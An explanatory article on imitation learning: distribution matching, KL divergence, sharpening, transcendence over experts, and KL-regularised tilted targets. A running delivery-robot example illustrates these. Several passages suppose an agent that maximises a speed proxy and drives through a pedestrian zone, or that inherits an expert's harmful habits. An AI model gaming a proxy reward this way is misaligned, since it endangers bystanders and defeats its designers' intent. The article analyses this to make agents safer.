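# Exceeding the expert when an agent's target is fitted to expert outcomes

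## What is a target fitted to expert outcomes, and what counts as beating the expert?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a language model learns from records of an expert's behavior. The expert may be a person, a group of people or another model. In the simplest version, the agent learns to copy the expert's action in each situation. In another version, which researchers call distribution matching, engineers estimate how often each outcome occurs when the expert acts. They use that distribution as a target and train the agent until it produces each outcome about as often as the expert does.

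A target fitted to expert outcomes is attractive because nobody has to write down a score for good behaviour, and an agent that does what the expert does, about as often, should cause few surprises. The drawback is that an agent that matches the target perfectly is only as good as the expert. To do better, designers have to shift the target or add something to it, and each change takes the agent further from behaviour that anyone has observed. How far the agent can exceed the expert, and at what risk, depends on fairly simple mathematics of outcome distributions.

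### Policies, trajectories and occupancy measures

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent at each step is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a reward to each step. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards, in which the reward at time t is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1 so that later rewards count less.

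The same policy can generate many different trajectories. The occupancy measure condenses them into one distribution, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s) π(a|s)

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. With γ = 0.9, the first step carries 10 per cent of the total weight, the second 9 per cent and the third 8.1 per cent. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Some papers, including *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020), omit this factor, which changes only the scale.

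Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights. The expected reward at time t is the sum over all pairs of P(s_t = s) π(a|s) r(s, a). Multiply by (1 − γ)γ^t, add over all times, and collect the terms that contain the same r(s, a). The quantity multiplying r(s, a) is then d_π(s, a), which gives the result that Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, state as a proposition:

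J(π) = Σ r(s, a) d_π(s, a)

So return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. If one occupancy measure is an even blend of two others, its return is the average of theirs. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the occupancy measures possible in a given finite environment form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner comes from a policy that never randomises. For any fixed reward, then, at least one of the best policies never randomises.

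### The delivery example

The same arithmetic works for the outcomes of whole trajectories. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a human courier, and every delivery ends in one of four ways. The proxy reward is the company's score for speed. The true value is what the designers care about, and the robot may never observe it.

| Outcome | Courier's probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
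| Late | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| On time | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Early | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Early, by driving through a pedestrian zone | 0.001 | 4 | −20 |

The courier's mean true value is 0.60 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × 20 = 0.778, and the mean proxy reward is 0.802. Proxy and true value agree on the first three rows. On the fourth, the speed score doubles but the true value drops to −20. The courier takes that shortcut only once in a thousand deliveries, so the two means differ by just 0.024.

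### Estimating the target

Behavioural cloning, which simply copies the expert's actions, treats each recorded decision separately. A small error can take the agent into a state the expert never visited, where it has no recorded actions to copy, and more errors follow. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, the agent's shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the number of steps. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared cloning with occupancy matching on simulated robots. They attributed most of occupancy matching's advantage to the agent visiting similar states to the expert.

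One way to obtain a target is to fit a density model, a network that takes a state-action pair and estimates how often the expert produces it. Kim and colleagues trained such a model, froze it, and ran reinforcement learning with its log-density as the reward, plus a bonus for spreading visits widely. They tried two kinds of model. An autoregressive model treats the pair as a list of numbers and predicts each number from the ones before it, and it is trained to give the recorded pairs higher probability. An energy-based model returns only a relative score, which determines the log-density up to an unknown additive constant. That is enough, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

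The alternative is to train a discriminator, a classifier that tells the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, without ever writing the target down. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out the algebra. Given equally many samples from both sides, the best possible classifier outputs

c = expert frequency / (expert frequency + agent frequency)

and log c − log(1 − c) then equals the log of the expert's frequency divided by the agent's. The agent receives that number as its reward. Say the robot currently drives through the pedestrian zone in 5 per cent of deliveries. The reward for doing so is log(0.001/0.05), about −3.9, while each of the other outcomes, if the robot keeps them in the courier's proportions, earns about +0.05. As the robot gives up the shortcut the penalty shrinks, and it reaches zero when the frequencies agree. In practice training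 alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy, which can be unstable.

Burnwal and colleagues attribute this reward to GAIL, the best-known discriminator method. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the reward belongs to AIRL, a close relative of GAIL, and that GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, together with an entropy term.

The original GAIL paper, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), explains why one would fit a model instead of using raw counts. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most of a large environment unvisited, so matching the counts exactly would bar the agent from every state-action pair that happens to be missing. But when the demonstrations contain no examples of a behaviour, any figure a fitted model gives for it comes from the model's own assumptions. A log of 500 courier deliveries, for example, has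 a 61 per cent chance of containing no trip through the pedestrian zone.

### What minimising the KL divergence involves

The KL divergence from the agent's outcome distribution p to the target q is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p || q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) − H(p)

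where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's outcomes are spread. To minimise KL(agent || target), then, an agent has to produce outcomes that are probable under the target and also keep its own entropy high.

In the delivery example, a robot that always arrives on time has the best possible average log-probability, log 0.60 = −0.51, and zero entropy, so its divergence is 0.51 nats. A robot that reproduces the courier's frequencies has a worse average log-probability, −0.90, but its entropy of 0.90 exactly offsets this, so its divergence is zero. Without the entropy term, the optimum would be to arrive on time every time.

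KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(target || agent), often called forward KL, becomes infinite if the agent never produces an outcome the target includes, and *TMPO* (2026) uses this property to argue for better coverage. KL(agent || target), or reverse KL, adds nothing for an outcome the agent avoids. *TMPO* overstates this by concluding that an agent can collapse onto one outcome without penalty. The always-punctual robot does collapse this way, and it has a reverse KL of 0.51 nats. Reverse KL penalises more heavily the outcomes that the agent produces too often and that are rare in the target. For the robot that uses the pedestrian zone in 5 per cent of deliveries and otherwise keeps the courier's proportions, KL(agent || target) is 0.148 and KL(target || agent) is 0.046. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, drawn to one peak of the target, and forward KL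 as mass-covering. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels fit models too restricted to match the target. A flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, approaches the same target in either direction.

### Targets in place of rewards

A reward and a target distribution carry much of the same information. For any reward r(x) over outcomes, define the target

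q(x) = exp(r(x))/Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann distribution. Since log q(x) = r(x) − log Z, minimising KL(agent || target) amounts to maximising expected reward plus entropy. Going the other way, a target defines a reward, r(x) = log q(x).

For the courier, the second conversion gives a reward of −0.51 for on-time delivery, −1.20 for lateness, −2.31 for early arrival and −6.91 for the pedestrian zone. Lateness gets a higher reward than early arrival because the courier is late more often than early. A fitted target reflects how often each outcome occurred, which indicates the outcome's value only to the extent that the expert was competent.

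The two forms are only partly interchangeable, because the entropy term has no equivalent among fixed rewards. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some distributional goals, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, no fixed reward over state-action pairs has the same solutions. Every fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy, but in some environments no deterministic policy achieves the most even spread. They instead let the reward change during training in response to the agent's behaviour, and average the resulting policies. The discriminator's reward also changes with the agent's behaviour.

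When many outcomes earn the same maximal reward, expected reward does not determine how an agent should divide its probability among them, so a policy that always produces the same one is still optimal. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) adopts a Boltzmann target for this reason. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the narrowing of outcomes that engineers see in practice to the expected-return objective itself. It finds that the usual explanations, weak exploration and weak regularisation, are incomplete.

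A target can also be easier to write down than a reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) observe in *f-IRL* that a designer may find it simpler to specify that the expert never enters certain unsafe states than to tune a penalty until the agent avoids them. Ghasemipour and colleagues taught simulated robot arms a range of pushing behaviours from hand-drawn state distributions, without a reward function or demonstrations.

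*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) presents the most general proposal, in which one target distribution serves as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Perception brings the agent's beliefs into line with its inputs, action brings future inputs into line with the target, and both reduce a single KL divergence. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the target is exp(r)/Z. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Hafner and colleagues also grant that KL minimisation can describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour, by taking that behaviour as the target, so everything of substance lies in the choice of target.

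The most important safety argument concerns errors in the reward. The exact maximum of a learned or hurriedly written reward is a likely place for a mistake, and a maximising agent will settle there. An agent with a Boltzmann target spreads its probability over all the outcomes that score fairly well, so one faulty outcome should carry little weight if acceptable outcomes greatly outnumber faulty ones or the error is small. In the delivery example, exponentiating the proxy rewards gives a target that sends the robot through the pedestrian zone in 83 per cent of deliveries, for a mean true value of about −16.4. The zone's share would fall below 1 per cent if there were a thousand distinct ways of arriving early, each with a proxy reward of 2, and still only one way through the zone. Fitting the target to the courier gives a different protection, because the shortcut starts with a probability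 of 0.001 whatever its score. A tilted target, which multiplies the expert's frequencies by exp(reward/β), keeps some of that protection.

A target does not guarantee better scores either. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected distribution matching to do well on moral dilemmas, where several answers can be defensible. They trained two language models with FlowRL, which fits a Boltzmann target, and with four methods that maximise reward. On the benchmark's real-world dilemmas, the Qwen2.5-7B model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.60 with FlowRL and to 0.67 with DAPO, the strongest maximiser. DAPO also led in the other comparisons, though FlowRL beat two of the maximisers, PPO and GRPO, in every comparison. The researchers found that high-scoring answers to the dilemmas were more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems, which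 left less variety to preserve. Their experiment measured success on the rubric that supplied the reward and did not test what happens when the reward is wrong, so it is much more relevant to the case for diversity than to the case for safety.

### Three senses of beating the expert

The most direct standard is a higher average true value, which for the robot means above 0.778. Always arriving on time would average 1, and copying the courier but avoiding the pedestrian zone would average 0.799. A robot can also beat the courier's average while doing worse on the outcome that matters most. If it is early in 95 per cent of deliveries and drives through the zone in the other 5 per cent, it averages 0.9 but uses the zone fifty times as often as the courier. A higher proxy reward is no evidence either way, since a robot that always took the shortcut would have a proxy reward of 4 and a true value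 of −20.

When the records come from several experts, a stricter standard is to beat the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say a model achieves transcendence when its average reward exceeds that of the best individual expert in its training data, on the same test inputs. In their chess experiments, the model had to exceed the highest rating of any player whose games it had seen. Suppose the delivery records come in equal parts from two couriers with mean true values of 0.900 and 0.656. Their pooled average is 0.778, so a robot that achieves 0.85 beats the pooled record but loses to the better courier. A robot that exactly matches the pooled distribution can never pass this test, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

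An agent can also surpass its experts by producing something none of them produced. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from the others and studies it with simulated experts who each know part of a web of invented facts. Some test questions require combining facts from two experts, so no single expert could answer them. A model can answer them if it learns the facts in a form that lets it combine them. Producing something new is different from achieving a higher average. A new outcome may be a bad one, and a robot that is always early beats the courier's average by repeating an outcome the courier sometimes produced.

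A fitted target can penalize this kind of novelty. In the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, the new questions lay outside the training data, where the training objective didn't directly constrain the answers. A target over outcomes does constrain new outcomes. Suppose a towpath opens that no courier has ever used, and it gets parcels there early and safely. If the target gives that route a probability of zero, KL(agent || target) becomes infinite if the robot ever takes it. If a density model gives the route a small positive probability, the size of the penalty depends on how the model fills in regions without data, and the model has no data to distinguish the towpath from a dangerous shortcut that couriers have also never used.

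## How good can an agent become from the expert's outcomes alone?

An agent that reproduces the expert's distribution exactly earns exactly the expert's average, whatever the reward. The proof takes one line. Average reward J is the sum of the rewards weighted by the occupancy measure d, so subtracting the agent's average from the expert's gives

J(expert) − J(agent) = Σ r(s, a) [d_expert(s, a) − d_agent(s, a)]

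When the occupancy measures are equal, every bracket is zero, so the sum is zero whatever the values of r. The result therefore holds for the proxy reward, for true value, and for rewards that nobody has written down.

By the same formula, an agent that departs from the expert and scores higher than it under some reward r scores lower under −r by the same amount. The occupancy measures contain no information about which of the two rewards is right, so to beat the expert, designers need a further signal or assumption about what is good.

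Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, state the limit in slightly weaker terms. The agent only has to match the expert's average on each function in some class, and if that class contains the true reward, the two perform equally well. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), accordingly describes imitation as a method that is not generally meant to outperform the expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that imitation has no mechanism for outperforming the expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. That is true of matching, but sharpening, discussed later in this section, is a partial exception. Agents in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) beat their demonstrators on Atari games and simulated robots, but they also received a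 bonus for exploring states away from the demonstrations.

The ceiling applies only to averages. Suppose a courier makes two deliveries per shift and tosses a coin before each shift to choose between the main road, where every delivery succeeds, and the back streets, where every delivery fails. A robot that tosses the coin before each delivery has the same occupancy measure and the same average of one success per shift. But the courier has at least one failure in half of all shifts, and the robot in three quarters of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that this gap can be large even over three steps if the agent's choices depend only on the current state and time. Their remedy is an agent that also keeps track of the reward collected so far. Matching whole trajectories would also close the gap, because it fixes the distribution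 of the total reward and not just its mean.

### The error bound and the inherited harm rate

No trained agent matches its target perfectly. The convenient measure of the mismatch is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

This is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each unit of moved probability can change the average reward by at most the distance between the best and the worst outcome, so

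|average under p − average under q| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × TV(p, q)

Training usually minimises a KL divergence instead. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), with the KL divergence taken in either order. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) uses the same step, with a looser constant, to relate the mismatch over whole trajectories to the mismatch in single actions. For occupancy measures, the bound applies to average reward per step. Dividing it by (1 − γ) gives the bound for the full discounted return, which is ten times larger when γ = 0.9.

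The robot that drives through the pedestrian zone in 5 per cent of deliveries and otherwise keeps the courier's proportions has a total variation of 0.049 from the courier. True values run from −20 to 2, a range of 22, so the bound allows a loss of 1.08. The actual loss is 1.02, from 0.778 to −0.241, which is close to the bound because all the moved probability went to the worst outcome. Pinsker's inequality is much looser here, allowing a loss of about 3.3 even with the smaller of the two KL divergences, 0.046 nats.

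The bound also applies to harm. If r is 1 for harmful outcomes and 0 for all others, the average reward is the harm rate. The agent's harm rate is therefore within TV of the expert's, and a perfectly matched agent has the same harm rate as the expert. The courier's rate is one in a thousand, so a fleet of perfectly matched robots making 10,000 deliveries a day would drive through the pedestrian zone about ten times a day.

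The guarantee is weak for rare harms unless the match is extremely close. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the robot uses the zone in at most 2 deliveries per thousand, training would have to reduce the KL divergence to 0.000002 nats.

It is easy to observe an agent inheriting the expert's errors when the expert is another model. *HuluOPD* (2026) trained two small medical models to imitate larger specialist models without any correct answers to check against. After training, the share of the small models' errors that fell on questions the specialist also got wrong rose from 38 to 64 per cent for one model and from 35 to 58 per cent for the other. The small models gained about 0.7 and 0.6 points for each point of the specialist's initial lead, and nothing where the specialist had no lead.

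Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that if the agent's per-step averages differ from the expert's by at most ε on every function in the class, its total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to εT. In their worst-case example, an agent steps off a cliff at the start with probability ε and then spends every remaining step at the bottom, so it loses about εT in expectation. An agent that copies the expert's actions one at a time can lose an amount proportional to εT².

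Another problem is that a small set of demonstrations makes the target itself wrong. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an expert who always takes the same action and lands in one of two states with equal probability. In 100 demonstrations the split could easily be 55 to 45 by luck. To match that split, an agent has to take the wrong action now and then, and if the over-represented state is a bad one, the agent does worse than the expert. In the worst case, the shortfall from matching shrinks only as H/√N, where H is the number of steps and N is the number of demonstrations. The shortfall from plain copying shrinks as H²/N, so copying does better once there are enough demonstrations.

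One solution is to run a copy of the expert many times in a simulator, using those runs where the copy is reliable and the raw demonstrations elsewhere. This averages out much of the randomness before matching begins.

### Matching states only, and targets out of reach

Records often show where the expert went but not what the expert did. A video of a car, for example, may show its position but not how the driver used the pedals. If the agent matches only the share of time spent in each state, the ceiling proof still works for rewards that depend on states alone, but the match no longer fixes rewards that depend on actions. Suppose two gear settings take a van along the same streets at the same times, but one uses twice as much fuel. A robot that matches the courier's positions may choose either setting, so it can use more or less fuel than the courier. If the state includes the fuel gauge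 reading, the robot must match the courier's fuel use too.

The agent may also be unable to reach the target because it has a different body or a less flexible policy. The closest distribution it can reach can then be better or worse than the expert's. Suppose bollards keep the robot out of the pedestrian zone. Minimising KL(agent || target) then scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes in proportion, which raises mean true value from 0.778 to 0.799. If a speed limiter instead prevents early arrival by either route, the same procedure gives a robot that is late in a third of deliveries and on time in the rest, and the mean falls to 0.667.

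The choice of divergence matters much more when the agent can't reach the target than when it can. Ke and colleagues consider a driver who passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Their agent can only steer around a single average direction with a fixed amount of spread. Forward KL, which heavily penalises missing anything the expert did, favours an average of the two paths, and the agent drives into the tree. Reverse KL favours one side, so the agent loses one of the expert's two routes but avoids the crash.

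Limiting the student model's flexibility can also help. If a supervisor's labels scatter around a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines, fitting removes much of the scatter. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. The student filters out the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent and inherits the rest, so a supervisor with large errors that the student filters out can be more useful than one with smaller errors that the student reproduces.

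An agent doesn't always need to match the expert to perform well. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) constructs a case in which an agent can earn the maximum reward without seeing any demonstrations, even though no number of demonstrations would let it match one particular optimal expert. This can happen when a question has many correct answers and the expert's choice among them follows no pattern that an agent could learn.

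### Several experts

Most large datasets come from many people, so the target is a mixture. Zhang and colleagues, who define transcendence as beating the best single expert, prove that matching can't achieve it in their setting. They assume k experts who are equally likely to label any given input x. With unlimited data and no limit on flexibility, the model with the lowest training loss is the average of the experts:

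f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which is at most the best expert's reward. This is their Proposition 1, and it is the same ceiling as before, now set by the best of the experts instead of a single expert.

The proof depends on each expert contributing the same share of the data on every kind of input. In practice lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption and derive a condition for two experts a and b: transcendence requires that, on average over the test inputs,

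(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of data from a − share of data from b) > 0

For the agent to outperform the experts, the better expert on a topic has to be over-represented in the data on that topic. Suppose one courier knows the harbour and another knows the old town, and each scores an average of 1 in the familiar district and 0.4 in the other. If half of all deliveries go to each district, either courier alone averages 0.7. If each courier supplies half the records in each district, a robot that matches those records also averages 0.7. But if 90 per cent of the records in each district come from the courier who knows it, the robot averages 0.94, which is better than either courier, while still matching its data exactly.

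Abreu and colleagues tested this with their simulated experts, who each knew 1 or 10 per cent of the invented facts and wrote more often about those they knew. With enough experts, the trained model answered almost all questions correctly, and accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to the facts they knew. By default the model gave its single most probable answer, so sharpening contributed to the result along with the experts' choice of topics.

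Combining facts from different experts proved harder. The model correctly answered 34 per cent of questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used shortcuts. Its accuracy passed 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Each of these gains depends on the experts knowing different things.

### Sharpening the target

Sharpening gets past the ceiling without any reward. It raises every probability in the target to a power α above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

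q_α(x) = q(x)^α / Σ q(x′)^α

Raising the outcome probabilities to a power α greater than 1, then renormalizing, makes likely outcomes more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Engineers usually describe this operation by its temperature, τ = 1/α, so squaring the probabilities corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. In the limit of zero temperature, the agent always produces the most probable outcome.

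For the courier, squaring turns 0.30, 0.60, 0.099 and 0.001 into 0.09, 0.36, 0.0098 and 0.000001. These sum to about 0.46, and dividing each by that sum gives the second row of the table.

| Power α | Late | On time | Early | Pedestrian zone | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the courier) | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.783 | 0.021 | 0.000002 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.0007 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.942 |
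| Without limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Squaring raises the mean from 0.778 to 0.826 and cuts trips through the pedestrian zone from one in a thousand to about two in a million. Both improvements occur because the courier's good outcome is common and the catastrophic one is rare. As α increases, the mean approaches 1.0, the value of always arriving on time. Always arriving early would be worth 2, but early arrival is less common than on-time arrival, so each increase in α makes it rarer, just as it does trips through the pedestrian zone.

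The limit is higher when the agent can tell situations apart, because sharpening then favours the most common outcome in each situation. Suppose a tenth of deliveries are on empty roads, and the courier is early for 90 per cent of those. A robot that sharpens each situation separately would be early on empty roads and on time elsewhere, so it would average 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues prove when this works. Their Proposition 2 states that sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert exactly when always choosing the most probable answer does. (Their formula for temperature exponentiates the probabilities themselves, while the usual one exponentiates their logarithms. Both end at the most probable answer, which is all that the proof needs.)

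Two special cases show where the gain comes from. In the first, a single expert picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best answer. With four possible answers and ρ = 0.8, the expert picks the best answer with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The expert is wrong most of the time, but the best answer is still the most common, so a model sampled at low temperature is always right. The same holds for any ρ below 1.

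The second case has several experts, each perfect on one part of the inputs and random everywhere else. Suppose three couriers serve three districts of equal size, with ten possible routes in each. Each courier always takes the best route in a different district and chooses at random in the other two. In the pooled records for any district, the best route has a share of 1/3 + (2/3)(1/10) = 0.4, and each of the others has about 0.07. Each courier alone takes the best route in 40 per cent of all deliveries, and so does a robot that chooses routes in the same proportions as the pooled records, as Proposition 1 implies. A robot that always follows the most common route in each district is right every time, because the random choices are spread evenly over the ten routes while the perfect courier's choices all go to the best one.

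Simulated experts gave the same result. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 experts who each got only 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent mistakes. The model's most probable answers were correct more than 80 per cent of the time, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human chess games, which contain real mistakes and have well-established player ratings. They trained transformer models with 50 million parameters on games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against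 three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. Near temperature 1, they did not clearly surpass their data, which agrees with Proposition 1. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its data at any temperature.

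The gain came mostly from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.80 to 39.95 per cent. It made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 percentage points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top move more often, 29.6 per cent of the time instead of 22.6. This fits the idea that weaker players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at some decisive point, each in a different way.

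To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. Variety fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players may share more of their weaknesses, which a vote cannot remove.

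The explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets and on positions that come mainly from the opening and the endgame. A small model that plays without seeing the board may also have its own limit near 1500. A later imitation model, with better data and a larger network, was much stronger. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a billion games between players rated 1800 or above. Always choosing its most probable legal move, the model reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale, and a version trained further on games by players rated 2200 or above reached 1890. Stockfish's scale is not the Lichess scale, so these ratings do not show whether either model surpassed the players it learned from.

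### Sharpening language models

Since 2025 researchers have applied the same idea to language models, with the model's own distribution as the target. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened the distribution over whole answers with α = 4, without training or a reward. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reached 78.5 per cent. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, sharpening scored 57.3 per cent and reinforcement learning 53.7 per cent. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which uses a sampling method that needs less computation, also matched or beat reinforcement learning in several settings. Much of what these models gained from rewards was apparently already available in their original distributions.

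Karan and Du also prove that sharpening a whole answer differs from lowering the temperature at each word. Suppose a courier turns left 44 per cent of the time, always onto the same route, and turns right 56 per cent of the time, split evenly between two routes. Squaring the probabilities of the first turn keeps right ahead, by 0.314 to 0.194. If we square the probabilities of complete routes instead, left is more likely than the two right-hand routes combined, by 0.194 to 0.157, because the most common single route starts with a left turn. Lowering the temperature at each word scored only 69.0 per cent on MATH500.

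A weakness of sharpening is that its result depends on how finely the target divides the outcomes, even when the courier's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the courier's late deliveries all use one congested road, while the on-time deliveries use 60 different routes, each with a probability of 0.01. Squaring the route probabilities now makes the robot late in 85 per cent of deliveries, and its mean true value falls to 0.24.

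Something like this happened when Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely. One model collapsed into answers too short to be useful, because a short answer has fewer word probabilities to multiply together and so tends to be more probable than any one long answer. Earlier sampling methods had avoided the problem because they never got close to the sharpened distribution. According to Talwar and colleagues, those methods mostly selected the most probable answer from a limited number of attempts, and simple selection of this kind reproduced most of their gains. Close matching did help one model that was already good at the task, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and from 35.9 to 41.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

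Repeating the process adds little. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling from the sharpened distribution with sixteen candidates added 12.4 points to an untrained model's score. Training the model to imitate that distribution gave 11.6 of those points with a single answer per question, and applying the sampler again added only 1.6. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*: a model that improves by judging its own answers cannot create information it did not already contain. Mild sharpening can still make rare good answers more likely. Talwar and colleagues found that with α = 1.5 a model solved more problems in at least one of many attempts than before, though stronger sharpening reduced the number.

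### When most experts make the same mistake

Sharpening strengthens whatever is most common, including errors. If the first two rows of the courier's record are swapped, so that the courier is late 60 per cent of the time and on time 30 per cent, the mean true value is 0.478. Squaring lowers it to 0.238, and in the limit the robot is always late. Sharpening can make harmful behaviour more common in the same way. If couriers in one town believe that vans may use the pedestrian zone, and 60 per cent of trips there go through it, squaring raises the share to at least 69 per cent, and a power of 4 raises it to at least 83 per cent.

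The proofs avoid this outcome by assuming that mistakes are random, but language models' mistakes often are not. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but right answers were sometimes outvoted.

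Better reasoning does not remove the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. The models made fewer mistakes, but agreement between their answers became weaker evidence that an answer was right.

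A shared mistake need not worsen a model's answers to other questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because nearly all of those answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, the model's majority answers to these problems were consistently wrong, but its scores on two separate mathematics tests had improved.

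Wilson and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each wrong label pushes the model in some direction, and if the wrong labels on different problems push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel over a large batch. In the five models they examined, errors from majority voting were as unrelated as randomly assigned rewards. Training on checked answers still gave better final results. Their analysis also indicates that training on majority votes would go wrong when the errors on many problems have a common cause. The couriers' belief about pedestrian zones is such a cause, because it produces the same mistake in every town that has a pedestrian zone.

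## How does a KL penalty turn the expert's distribution into a better target?

Sharpening favours whatever the expert does most often, so it cannot tell a common success from a common mistake. A reward can, but a robot that only maximises the company's speed score will drive through the pedestrian zone on every delivery. The usual compromise is to give the agent the reward and charge it for departing from the expert:

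J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p || q)

Here p is the agent's outcome distribution, q is the expert's and r is the reward. The weight β sets the penalty for KL divergence from q, in units of reward per nat. An agent that maximises J still matches a target, but the target is now a reweighted version of the expert's distribution.

### Deriving the tilted target

To find the best p, write r(x) as β log exp(r(x)/β) and combine the two sums:

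J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / (q(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z = Σ q(x) exp(r(x)/β), turns them into a probability distribution, the tilted target:

q_β(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p || q_β)

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q_β, so the tilted target uniquely maximizes J. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the identity also applies to an agent that cannot reach the tilted target. Among the distributions that agent can produce, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL divergence from the tilted target.

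GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outcomes x and y by taking the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log [q_β(x)/q_β(y)] = log [q(x)/q(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

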